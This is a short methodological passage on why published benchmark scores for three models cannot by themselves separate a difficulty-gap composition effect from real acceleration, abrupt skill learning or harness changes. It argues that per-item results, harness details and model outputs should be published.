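The published scores of 48%, 51% and 88% are not enough to identify the cause. Even the corrected scores of 49%, 53% and 80% fit several explanations. On a benchmark with a gap, steady improvement could produce them. On the even benchmark, they would mean that ability rose by 0.24 from P to Q and by 1.7 from Q to R, a sevenfold acceleration. The scores would also fit an all-or-nothing scoring rule, an abruptly learned skill, or opposite trends that stopped cancelling each other out.

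More aggregate scores only partly help to tell a composition effect from other causes. Scores from intermediate models show how sudden the jump is, and scores from repeated training runs show whether it depends on luck. But if every run follows the same smooth curve, neither can distinguish a gap in the questions' difficulty from a real acceleration in ability. Readers also can't rule out a change in measurement if developers change their evaluation harness without saying so.

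Publishing right-or-wrong results for each item, the item versions and the harness would be enough for the second and third checks and would expose most problems with the first. The fourth also requires the models' full answers or probabilities. The last two require more training runs, which only a few developers can afford at the largest scale.
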